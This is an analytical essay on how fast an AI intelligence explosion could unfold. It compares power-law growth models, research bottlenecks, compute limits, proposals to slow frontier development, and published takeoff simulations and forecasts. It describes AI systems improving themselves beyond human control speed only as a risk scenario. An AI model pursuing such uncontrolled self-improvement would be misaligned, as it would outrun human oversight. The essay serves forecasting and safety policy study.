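Evidence about how AI research works can narrow the range far more than indifference can. Phil Goetz raised the most important evidence in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky. He wrote that an AI's self-improvement is tied to the human timescale at the start, because humans will do all the work of improving the AI, possibly for many years, until it is very intelligent. He added that for a while after that, it will still rely on the human economy to build its parts.

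Christiano sharpened the idea in a later conversation with Yudkowsky. He claimed that when AI takes over its own improvement from people, the timescale will be the same as it was under human researchers. His reason was that AI should get continuously better at making further AI progress without human input. If so, at some point it must do this about as well as people do, and progress will then run at about the speed people had already reached.

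In the power-law model, suppose that human research was doubling capability once a year at the handover. For the whole thousandfold rise to take less than six months, p would have to be about 3.9, so that each doubling of capability made improvement 15 times as fast. For it to take less than a month, p would have to be above 18, with each doubling making improvement more than 300,000 times as fast. These conclusions don't depend on whether we measure capability by A, √A or A², because changing the unit alters both the starting doubling time and the exponent, and the effects cancel. If self-improvement starts at a human pace and follows anything like a power law, we can practically rule out a takeoff that lasts hours or days from the handover.

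Growth that starts this way can still finish fast. At p = 2, more than a year of visible acceleration comes before the last tenfold gain, which takes less than five days.

"Human pace" also covers a range of starting speeds, and the band moves with them. It runs from 0.52 to 1.07 if capability was doubling every three months at the handover, and from 1.13 to 3.16 if it was doubling every three years. A human-paced start removes the extreme timescales that made soft takeoff look improbable, but the probability left in the band depends on how fast people are improving AI at the handover and on what we believe about p.

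The serious reply is that the handover from human to AI research might not be smooth. Yudkowsky told Christiano that, above some sufficiently high level of ability, progress takes off as it did when humans emerged from earlier hominids. In the 2008 post he had suggested, more specifically, that because computing hardware has run far ahead of our understanding of how to make it think, getting the theory right could cause a "huge, discontinuous jolt". The speed of human research beforehand would then be a poor guide to the speed of the AI's research afterwards. Goetz could not use it as his starting point, though he was questioning only the first year or decade of the trajectory.

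The jolt needn't be huge to matter. At p = 1, a sudden fivefold increase in research speed cuts the thousandfold rise from ten years to two, at the edge of the band. A twelvefold increase cuts the doubling time to one month, which puts the whole band below exponential growth. But if some of the work can't use extra resources, a one-off jump in resources speeds up research by a smaller factor than the jump. Yudkowsky allowed for this in his pessimistic case of an AI that takes over poorly defended computers.

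## Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and other brakes

A narrow band of growth laws can still be likely if something in the process pushes growth towards it. When Goetz suggested in 2008 that negative feedback might do this, Yudkowsky asked for an example other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. But diminishing returns produce steady exponential growth as long as research effort keeps growing, and no parameter needs an exact value. Charles Jones, the economist behind the linearity critique, based a model of research on this idea.

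### A growing number of researchers

Jones writes progress as

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 0.5, four times as many people make progress only twice as fast, because they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves A by the same percentage every year, and if β is 1, it adds the same absolute amount each year.

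Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = δ·L^λ·A^(−β). More researchers raise it, and past progress lowers it. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the growth rate itself changes according to

(dg/dt)/g = λ·n − β·g

Growth slows when g is above λ·n/β, because the right side is then negative, and speeds up when g is below that level. So for all positive λ, β and n, g settles at λ·n/β = r·n, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio.

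If the number of researchers doubles every year, A eventually doubles every 1/r years, and a thousandfold rise takes about 10/r years. Any r between 0.5 and 5 puts that rise in the 2-to-20-year band.

The feedback also returns growth to its usual rate after a sudden gain in productivity. Suppose λ and β are both 1, the number of researchers doubles every year, and an insight suddenly makes every researcher ten times as productive. Growth jumps to ten times its usual rate, then falls to 1.8 times that usual rate after one year and 1.1 times after three. Capability ends up ten times as high as it would have been, which puts the field about 3.3 years ahead.

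Jones's model also weakens Yudkowsky's 2013 argument that any steady rise in difficulty strong enough to prevent an explosion would have stopped human engineers from making exponential progress. With λ = 1 and β = 3, improvements get much harder to make, but a research workforce growing by 6 per cent a year still produces 2 per cent annual growth.

The history of economic growth is consistent with a bottleneck. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output accelerated over 10,000 years, while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150. He argues that growth theory and the demographic transition can explain both facts. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so the number of people with ideas no longer grew in step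 with technology.

### When AI does the research

AI could reconnect that loop. Suppose AI systems do all the research, C is the computing power they run on, and A is the efficiency of their software. Doubling either one lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C·A. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power fixed, this is the power law with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is below 1, growth slows down, as it did when the number of human researchers stopped growing.

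Duplicated work still limits the explosion. As long as ideas don't get easier to find, β can't be negative, so p can't exceed 1 + λ. If λ is 0.6 and software efficiency starts out doubling once a year, a thousandfold rise takes at least 2.4 years. Under these assumptions, the rise takes between 2 and 20 years for every r above about 0.77, including the whole explosive range. On the fastest of these paths, software efficiency would be doubling every six days by the end, which would be hard to live through.

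Computing power is in fact growing. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If computing power C grows at a rate n and r is below 1, software efficiency settles into steady growth at r·n/(1 − r). The factor 1/(1 − r) is the same one that multiplies human progress in a chain reaction with k below 1.

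If computing power doubles every seven months, software efficiency would also double every seven months at r = 0.5. A thousandfold rise in efficiency would take 2 to 20 years for r between about 0.23 and 0.74. This range is broad, and growth within it is stable. But companies can't keep doubling their chips every seven months for 20 years on ordinary budgets, so at the lower values of r, the growth in computing power will probably end before efficiency has risen a thousandfold.

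### Computing power for experiments

So far the model treats computing power as something that only runs researchers. They also need it to test their ideas, and thinking faster doesn't make the chips run faster. Economists represent two inputs like these with a constant-elasticity production function:

E = [a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

E is total research effort, which replaces L in Jones's equation, K is the computing power for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes a product of powers of the two inputs (the Cobb–Douglas form), so enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power.

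If σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and E approaches

K·(1/(1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ))

which doesn't contain L at all. Past a certain point, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, because they are all waiting for experiments.

For a worked example, take λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so r is 2 and the model without a bottleneck has p = 1.5. Let software efficiency start out doubling once a year, set L = A, and hold K at 1. With a = 0.9 and σ = 0.5,

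E = 1/(0.9/A + 0.1)

If a project spends nine tenths of its time on thinking and one tenth on experiments, and AI speeds up only the thinking, the experiments limit the overall speedup. The project can't go more than ten times as fast, however fast the thinking gets.

| Rise in A | Doubling time, no bottleneck | Doubling time, with bottleneck | Years taken, no bottleneck | Years taken, with bottleneck |
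|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 months | 12 months | 0 | 0 |
| 9-fold | 4 months | 7 months | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 81-fold | 6 weeks | 12 months | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 12 days | 3.2 years | 2.8 | 11.4 |

Without the bottleneck, A becomes infinite after 2.9 years. With it, growth speeds up for a little over two years, peaks at about 1.7 times its starting rate, and falls back to that starting rate before the end of the fifth year. Slow growth then continues under the power law with p = 0.5, run at nearly ten times the original speed. The whole rise falls inside the human-timescale band.

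How well the brake works depends on σ. The next table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| σ | Greatest possible speed-up of research | Time for a thousandfold rise | Doubling time at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 50 years | 18 years |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 11.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.8 | 10,000 times | 3.8 years | 7.5 weeks |
| 1 | No limit | 3.4 years | 3 weeks |

At σ = 0.8 the limit still exists, but it is too far away to matter during a thousandfold rise. The economist's distinction between σ below 1 and σ above 1 therefore determines whether an explosion can last forever, but is much less informative about the next few years. Here, any elasticity above about 0.4 gives a total time of 2 to 20 years, though at the higher elasticities growth speeds up sharply towards the end.

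If companies keep buying chips for experiments, K grows too. Once labour is abundant, research effort is proportional to K, and the equation is again Jones's, with chips in place of people. The growth rate of software efficiency settles at r times that of K, so AI grows at a human pace as long as chip factories do.

The natural reply is that clever researchers need fewer experiments, because they can test ideas on small models, stop bad runs early and predict some results instead of measuring them. Better software also reduces the compute needed to train a given model. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency, A, lets a laboratory run 2^φ times as many useful experiments on the same chips. When labour is abundant, the exponent becomes 1 + λφ − β, so growth still explodes if φ is above 1/r. This means each doubling of A must allow more than about 41 per cent more experiments at r = 2,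 or about 78 per cent more at r = 1.2.

The argument about experiments is over whether lessons from small models carry over to large ones, and general considerations don't settle it. If the lessons carry over, φ could be close to 1 and there would hardly be a bottleneck. If the important effects appear only in the largest models, each experiment requires a full-scale training run, and a laboratory that uses its efficiency gains to make those runs bigger won't be able to do more of them.

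A second reply is that AI can also improve the supply of chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50 per cent for the software loop alone, 65 per cent for the loop through chip technology, and 80 per cent for the loop through chip production. These are judgments about whether progress accelerates, not how fast. The two chip loops depend on laboratories and factories that take months or years to respond, so they could remove the limit on an explosion and still leave it slow.

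### The tasks that people still do

Research consists of many tasks, and AI may be able to do only some of them. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled this in 2019, treating each task as an input that the others can't fully replace. If a project has equally long steps done one after another, and AI makes half of them instantaneous, the project goes twice as fast. If AI makes 90 per cent of them instantaneous, it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times.

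An AI that is superhuman at most of a scientist's work might speed up science surprisingly little. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three quantities that determine the effect in any field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Benchmarks mostly measure the second.

Automation doesn't stop at a fixed share. Suppose AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks every year and does them almost instantly. Research effort then doubles every year and A doubles every 1/r years, so growth is again exponential. Aghion and his co-authors used a version of this argument to show how a long period of automation can leave an economy's growth rate roughly constant. Each wave of machines makes some tasks cheap, and the economy then depends more on the tasks that are still expensive.

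One weakness of this brake is that the pace of automation probably depends on A, because a better AI learns new tasks as well as doing its current ones faster. We therefore can't assume that the remaining human share of the work falls at a human pace. If that share shrinks in proportion to A^(−φ), research effort grows as A^φ and we are back to the condition that φ must exceed 1/r.

The other is what happens when the last task is automated. When 99 per cent of tasks are automated, the remaining human work limits research to a hundred times its old speed. At 100 per cent that limit disappears, and growth follows the power law with exponent 1 + λ − β, starting from a pace that is already a hundred times faster. This looks much more like Yudkowsky's jolt than a smooth handover. The change would be less abrupt if the last tasks were also the hardest to automate, or if experiments were still slow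 when AI took them over.

### Ceilings

Software can't improve for ever on a fixed set of chips, since some minimum amount of computation is presumably needed for any given task. The simplest way to add a ceiling to the power law is

dA/dt = c·A^p·(1 − A/Amax)

At p = 1 this gives a logistic curve. A grows nearly exponentially at first, slows noticeably at about half of Amax, and then levels off.

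A ceiling limits the size of a takeoff and rules out a singularity for every p, but it does very little to slow it. With an initial doubling time of one year, p = 2 and a ceiling at 100 times the starting level, A reaches 90 times its starting level in 1.52 years, compared with 1.43 years without a ceiling. An AI 100 times as capable as the first one to match human researchers might be enough to cause what Yudkowsky feared.

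A ceiling slows growth much more if it begins to hold researchers back long before they reach it. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the number of doublings left before the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten thousand times the starting level, a thousandfold rise that begins at one doubling a year takes 18.4 years, compared with 10.1 under the logistic law with p = 1. Someone who expects a ceiling to produce a soft takeoff needs a reason to think that improvements get steadily scarcer along the way, which is a claim about β.

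In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) base their forecast on three factors, which are the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to later software research and the distance to the limits of efficiency. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year. In their model, the distance to the limits mainly affects how big the explosion is.

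### Linked technologies

The brakes above look weaker when several technologies improve one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. Technological feedback loops arise because better software and chips help researchers improve both, and economic ones arise because higher output pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

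A stripped-down version shows how the strengths combine. Suppose AI labour is the product of software efficiency, chip quality and the number of chips, and let it grow at a rate G. If AI does a share f of the tasks in some field, and the tasks combine in the Cobb–Douglas way, then research effort in that field grows by f·G on account of AI. The technology in that field therefore grows by r·f·G. Software and chip quality each have their own r and f, and the number of chips grows by some fraction s of G, because a richer economy buys more of them. AI labour then explodes if

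r_software·f_software + r_chips·f_chips + s > 1

An explosion doesn't require any single loop to pass 1, as long as the loops together do. If AI does all software research and r_software is 0.7, the software loop alone falls short. But if AI also does a tenth of chip research, and r_chips is, say, 4, the sum is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, before counting any extra investment. An argument that software returns are too low for an explosion is therefore incomplete unless it accounts for the other loops.

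Davidson and his co-authors calibrated their condition with published estimates of the returns to research. The calibration requires only today's labour share of income, the degree of diminishing returns in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. They calculate that if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 per cent is enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods, because returns have diminished much less in hardware than elsewhere.

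Growth also responds very unevenly to automation. Automating 8 per cent of tasks doubles steady growth, and automating another 5 percentage points removes the limit on growth. In a simple simulation matched to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

These thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because of the column's stated Cobb–Douglas assumption. Under it, if AI does 13 per cent of research tasks, a millionfold increase in AI labour makes research about six times as fast. If σ is 0.5 and the share is the same, that increase speeds up research by at most 15 per cent, because people still have to do the other 87 per cent of tasks. As AI workers become more numerous, adding more becomes less valuable and the extra growth trails off. The column calls this "endogenous dampening", a term from work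 by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

Davidson and his co-authors think bottlenecks of this kind are important, but they also show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset them. Their six-year figure leaves the bottlenecks out, so it applies only if they don't slow growth. Even above the threshold, output may take many decades to diverge if the feedback loops are only just strong enough, as it does under a power law whose exponent is only slightly above 1.

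### Deliberate pacing

The keyhole argument treats growth as something people can't control. Fermi's team hit a much narrower target because they could see where it was and move the control rods. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues for something similar with AI. Amodei writes that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that developers must improve their models more slowly. He wants independent evaluators inside the companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if people spent it on alignment.

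Amodei followed this with a more specific scheme in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a government agency could extend the wait.

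Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei said the company needed better safeguards and alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would be extended if security was still inadequate in January. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic will also try a 14-day version of the waiting period, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

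A waiting period sets a minimum generation time if a company can build each model only after the wait on the previous one has ended. With a 60-day wait, a thousandfold rise in capability would then take more than two years as long as no model was more than about 1.76 times as capable as the last. With a 14-day wait, the rise would take that long only if each model was at most about 14 per cent more capable than the last.

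Real companies, however, don't have to work in strict sequence. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, add waiting periods to a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations separate today's models from dangerous ones, in which case six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days even if nothing overlapped.

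A fixed wait is a weak control because it stays the same however fast capability grows. The agency's power to extend it matters more. If a regulator could hold every developer to at most a tenfold gain in capability per year, a thousandfold rise would take at least three years for any growth exponent and any starting speed, and the width of the band would no longer matter. The regulator would need a measure of capability that tracks danger, and would have to see gains inside the laboratory before a company acted on them. UA.News reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a corresponding ceiling, in the form of flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become.

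Competition is the oldest objection to all of this. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a slow AI loses to a faster one, and the same goes for a company that waits while its rivals don't. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei himself insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. He therefore backs tighter controls on chip exports. He wants the waiting period written into federal law because he doesn't trust voluntary promises to spread. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his September proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leadership dismissed the call as a Cold War tactic.

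The objection is weaker when the leaders are far ahead, because they can then slow down somewhat without losing their place. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have such a lead. But a leader six months ahead can spend only up to six months on caution, which is a lot if the dangerous part of a takeoff lasts weeks and very little if it lasts ten years.

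## What simulated takeoffs show across parameter values

One way to test the keyhole is to write the feedback loop and its brakes as equations, run them with many settings, and count how often a soft takeoff results. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* recalls Christiano and Buck Shlegeris as believing that it usually does, and links to a November 2019 comment by Shlegeris, then a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, in a question-and-answer thread. That comment is less certain. Shlegeris wrote that his "fake mathematical models" of AI progress mostly come out "looking pretty continuous", and that AI Impacts' catalogue of technologies that improved without sudden jumps had also moved him towards slow takeoff. But he sometimes felt that something has to "click" before a system becomes smart, and he ended by saying he was very confused.

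A continuous path can still be a hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense, so Shlegeris's models don't contradict him.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) makes his best-known argument without a simulation. He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the world. According to *Continuous takeoff is a bad name*, he was concentrating on the period before superintelligence. In a reply to the computer scientist Aaron Roth, he argued that the usual equations lead to a singularity, perhaps over years.

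### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's rule, that intelligence grows at a speed equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, needs a formula for each before anyone can run it. Sammy Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) supplies them. Write I for intelligence, and suppose that people push on it with a constant pressure c. If progress is exponential anyway, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = c·I. Once the system works on itself, its own intelligence adds to the pressure:

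dI/dt = (c + I)·I

When I is large, this is close to dI/dt = I², the power law with p = 2. Chip speed in Yudkowsky's chip-engineer scenario follows the same law, since it also grows as 1/(C − t).

In this equation, capability that starts at level I reaches infinity after a time of (1/c)·ln(1 + c/I). If the AI begins by contributing exactly as much as its human developers, that time equals one doubling time under human effort alone. A field that used to double its capability every eighteen months would therefore reach the singularity eighteen months after the AI began contributing.

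Every positive c gives an explosion here, but only because recalcitrance keeps falling. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, and if it rises in proportion to I, growth eventually becomes linear. Bostrom allowed for diminishing returns. The case for falling recalcitrance also assumes that the effort behind past progress was constant, which is doubtful because Intel's research spending grew.

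### Roth's model of diminishing returns

Roth's *Takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model* (2018) tests how much diminishing returns slow things down. Let R be the research done so far. Research accumulates at a speed equal to the system's intelligence, and intelligence depends on the research done:

dR/dt = I, with I = R^α

At α = 1, twice as much research gives twice as much intelligence, and growth is exponential. Intelligence in Roth's simulation passes a number with more than 300 zeros within 1,000 steps. At α = 0.5, intelligence rises in a straight line. If intelligence rises only as the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million steps. Growth is polynomial for every α below 1 and reaches a singularity for every α above 1. Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI research to be one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, which he thought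 unlikely.

Substituting one equation into the other gives dI/dt = α·I^(2 − 1/α), so the growth exponent p is 2 − 1/α. If intelligence starts out doubling once a year, a thousandfold rise takes 2 to 20 years for α between about 0.85 and 3.5. Roth found values of α from 0 to 1 plausible, but with that starting rate, most of them effectively produce a fizzle. At α = 0.5, the same rise would take more than 1,400 years.

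But Roth compared the shapes of the growth curves and left out the starting speed. If intelligence starts out doubling every day, takeoff happens at a human pace only when α is between about 0.44 and 0.53, and any higher value gives a faster takeoff. At α = 0.8, diminishing returns keep growth polynomial and rule out a singularity in this model, but the thousandfold rise still takes only 27 days, which is a hard takeoff.

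Christiano's reply (a later commenter credits it to "Paul") disputes Roth's assumption about returns. Roth treats α = 1 as the case without diminishing returns, in which each breakthrough adds the same amount to intelligence. Christiano thought it more natural, and more common in practice, for each clever trick to raise efficiency by a percentage. If every breakthrough adds 10 per cent, intelligence is 1.1^R and the exponent p becomes 2. In a similar example that Roth quotes from Scott Alexander, an AI starts at forty breakthroughs a year, and each one speeds it up by 10 per cent. Both call the growth exponential, but the AI would make infinitely many breakthroughs in about three months.

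Christiano's other point was that an AI can also build more machines. In economists' usual growth models, output is the product of capital K and technology, and some of the output goes into producing more of each. Let technology be R^ε, where ε may be very small. If K and R grow in proportion, R grows at a rate proportional to R^(1+ε), so it reaches infinity in finite time for every positive ε.

For output, the growth exponent is 1 + ε/(1+ε). With a starting doubling time of one year, a thousandfold rise in output takes between 2.8 and 10 years for every ε from 0 to 1. This is close to what *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* attributes to Christiano, because all the diminishing returns Roth considered now give a human-paced rise. The result holds because building machines takes time, and Christiano wrote that reaching the singularity might take years rather than weeks. With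 a starting doubling time of one week, the same equations give a thousandfold rise in less than three months.

### How abruptly self-improvement begins

Bostrom's equation switches self-improvement on all at once. Martin replaced the switch with a curve that rises gradually as the system gets smarter:

dI/dt = (c + f(I)·I)·I, where f(I) = s / (1 + e^(−d·(I − I_AGI)))

The function f gives the share of the AI's intelligence that it can usefully apply to itself. The parameter d sets how abruptly that share rises around I_AGI, the level at which the AI counts as generally intelligent, and s sets how strong self-improvement eventually becomes. An infinite d gives Bostrom's sudden switch. A more gradual onset gives more warning but also an earlier takeoff. In one set of runs, the system reached I_AGI after 1.5 units of time with d at 0.5, and after more than 2 units with the sudden switch.

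In Martin's post, takeoff is continuous for every finite d, because the curve jumps only if d is infinite. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* cites the large range of d that gives a continuous takeoff as evidence against a narrow window, but that range is wide by construction. For all positive s and d, f eventually approaches s, so growth approaches p = 2 and runs to a singularity instead of fizzling out.

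How long the rise takes depends on s and the old human pace. The table gives the time for a thousandfold rise from I_AGI, calculated from Martin's equation with the sudden switch and settings from one of his runs, in which c is 1 and I_AGI is 3.

| Strength s | If people doubled capability every year | If people doubled it every 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 229 years |
| 0.1 | 2.1 years | 49 years |
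| 0.5 | 9 months | 17 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 9.5 years |
| 2 | 2.7 months | 5.1 years |
| 5 | 34 days | 2.1 years |

The two columns show the same curves on different time scales. On the slow scale, every value of s from 0.5 to 5 gives a rise that takes 2 to 20 years, while on the fast scale only values up to about 0.1 do. Neither the equation nor the choice of s determines which time scale applies to AI.

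Martin tested Christiano's criterion with the 23-year clock, roughly the doubling time of the world economy, an assumption he called "irresponsible". With s = 5 and a gradual onset, the economy doubled in nine years, then in four, then in about one, so the takeoff counts as slow. With the sudden switch, he reported two 23-year doublings and then one of about a year, which fails the test. (The exact solution gives about 14 years for the second doubling, because the switch happens partway through it, but the path still fails.) The gradual path becomes infinite within about a year of the one-year doubling. These were only the second set of values he tried, which shows that the criterion is easy to satisfy in his model but not what share of the parameter space satisfies it.

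In his comments on the post, Martin noticed that most of his continuous scenarios still had fairly abrupt, steep curves. He suspected that people who argue about jumps also disagree, perhaps by orders of magnitude, about how fast progress would be after self-improvement begins.

The singularity also depends on how f, the share of its intelligence an AI can apply to itself, changes as the AI improves. If f eventually shrinks as 1/I because each improvement is harder to find than the last, growth changes from one exponential to a faster one and never reaches a singularity. If people doubled capability every two years and AI made progress four times as fast, the new doubling time would be six months and a thousandfold rise would take five years.

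### Simulations of projects and searches

In *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, simulates a civilisation whose completed projects help with later ones. He designed the simulation to address common objections to the intelligence explosion, such as that intelligence is a collection of skills rather than a single quantity, or that AI will consist of many specialised tools. It still produced explosions, and he was surprised that they occurred even when the number of scientists and the budget were fixed.

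One reader thought the curves looked like ordinary hyperbolic growth, speeding up without a break, much as Christiano expected. Kokotajlo mostly agreed, though a few runs had looked like a steady exponential that suddenly turned into a singularity. Another reader suspected a hidden assumption that no single project can make all the others easy. Such a project would be the simulation's version of Yudkowsky's jolt. Kokotajlo wrote that he still had to explore the settings systematically and consider whether his assumptions were realistic. So the simulation shows that explosions don't require a single number for intelligence, but we can't infer from it how common they are.

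A better AI is better at looking for the next algorithm. *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (niplav, 2020) represents this as a search through a space with many dimensions, in which each point is a possible algorithm. The program combines hill-climbing, which moves to a better neighbouring point, with brute force, which tries many points. The pseudonymous author gives the post a confidence rating of "highly unlikely".

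Such a model can give very different results, because whether improvement stalls depends on how many dimensions the modeller chooses and how far apart the peaks are. Hill-climbing stops at any point higher than its neighbours, however low that point is. To escape by brute force, the AI must search a wider region, and doubling the region's width multiplies the number of points by 2 in one dimension and by 1,024 in ten. Nobody has measured the number of dimensions or the distance between peaks for the space of real AI algorithms.

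### Davidson's compute-centric model

Calibrated models use estimated parameter values instead of arbitrary ones, so they give takeoff times in years. Davidson's 2023 model was the first detailed one. It defines takeoff as the time AI takes to go from performing 20 per cent of the world's cognitive tasks to performing all of them. This time equals the gap between the effective compute needed to train AI at each of these two levels, divided by the speed at which developers cross that gap.

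Davidson's median gap was about 3.5 factors of ten. He expected effective compute to grow by about 1.3 factors of ten a year during the crossing, up from about 1 a year over the previous decade, mainly because software would improve twice as fast. At that rate, the crossing would take roughly three years. It took half a year in his aggressive case, where the gap was one factor of ten, and 16 years in his conservative case, where the gap was eight.

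niplav (2024), in *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, gives the spread of the simulated durations, with a tenth percentile of 0.8 years and a ninetieth of 12.5. If the durations in between follow a log-normal curve, about 60 per cent lie between 2 and 20 years, about 35 per cent are shorter and about 5 per cent are longer. None is a true fizzle, because developers who move forward at any speed eventually cross a finite gap.

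These shares come from the ranges Davidson chose. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his median estimate for training a fully general AI was 10^36 arithmetic operations using 2020 algorithms. If his median had been about 10^31, he would have put about 40 per cent on a takeoff shorter than a year, compared with about 14 per cent on the log-normal reading of his original estimates. Even with the lower median, he would have put about half of his probability on a takeoff of one to ten years, so soft takeoff would have been far from improbable.

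niplav objected that the model doesn't let AI use computing power more efficiently than the human brain, which it credits with 10^15 operations a second. Brains are warm, wet, and slow at sending signals, and they hold only a few items in working memory. niplav was 80 per cent confident that the real ceiling is very high and 40 per cent confident that AI systems could move towards it within days. On this view, the smooth crossing is itself a mistake, because an algorithm that is 99 per cent finished usually doesn't work at all.

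Some evidence points the other way, and niplav admits part of it. Many surprising improvements to algorithms pay off only on problems too large to occur in practice, and results from running old chess programs on new hardware had also reduced niplav's optimism. Neural networks tend to improve gradually in training, unlike a half-written program. The 40 per cent figure is an intuition about algorithms, not a simulation result.

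### After full automation

Davidson and Houlden start their model where the 2023 model ends, with AI that can do all AI research. They hold computing power fixed and simulate only software, S:

dS/dt = a·(L^α·C^(1−α))^λ·S^(1−β)

L is the AI labour, which grows in proportion to S, and C is the computing power for experiments. λ and β are the exponents from Jones's equation, and α sets the weight of labour relative to experiments. The growth exponent is p = 1 + λα − β, and the returns ratio is r = λα/β.

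In the model, r falls by a fixed amount each time software doubles and reaches zero when software reaches its limit. Every run therefore ends in a plateau rather than a singularity. If r starts above 1, growth speeds up at first and slows down later.

For 2025 it was a careful attempt to turn guesses into a distribution. The program draws four quantities at random:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
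|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns ratio r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Gain from parallel labour, λα | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

In 57 per cent of runs, AI makes at least three years' worth of progress at today's pace within one year, which is rounded to a 60 per cent chance. This includes 18 per cent of runs with at least ten years' progress in one year and 39 per cent with between three and ten. In the other 43 per cent, AI never makes three years' progress in one year.

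About 42 per cent of the runs start with r below 1, and progress in those runs slows down from the first day. That share follows directly from the range and log-uniform distribution chosen for r.

The sampled values of r and λα imply growth exponents between 0.1 and 1.43. Even at the highest exponent, software that started out doubling once a year would take more than three years to improve a thousandfold. The fast runs are fast because software is already improving quickly when they begin. Davidson and Houlden put the recent doubling time of software at three months, and the initial speed-up cuts it to between six weeks and three days. At the median settings, software improves a thousandfold in a little over three months. Human researchers at the recent pace would need two and a half years, so a thousandfold rise is much less significant on this scale than on others.

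The initial speed-up alone can almost reproduce the headline results. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been responsible for half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress equal six years of software progress. The second column of the table shows how often a one-off boost to research from AI would be large enough if progress then continued at a constant speed, with no feedback.

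| Result | One-off boost, no feedback | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 60% | 57% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 17% | 18% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 21% | 41% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 0% | 12% |

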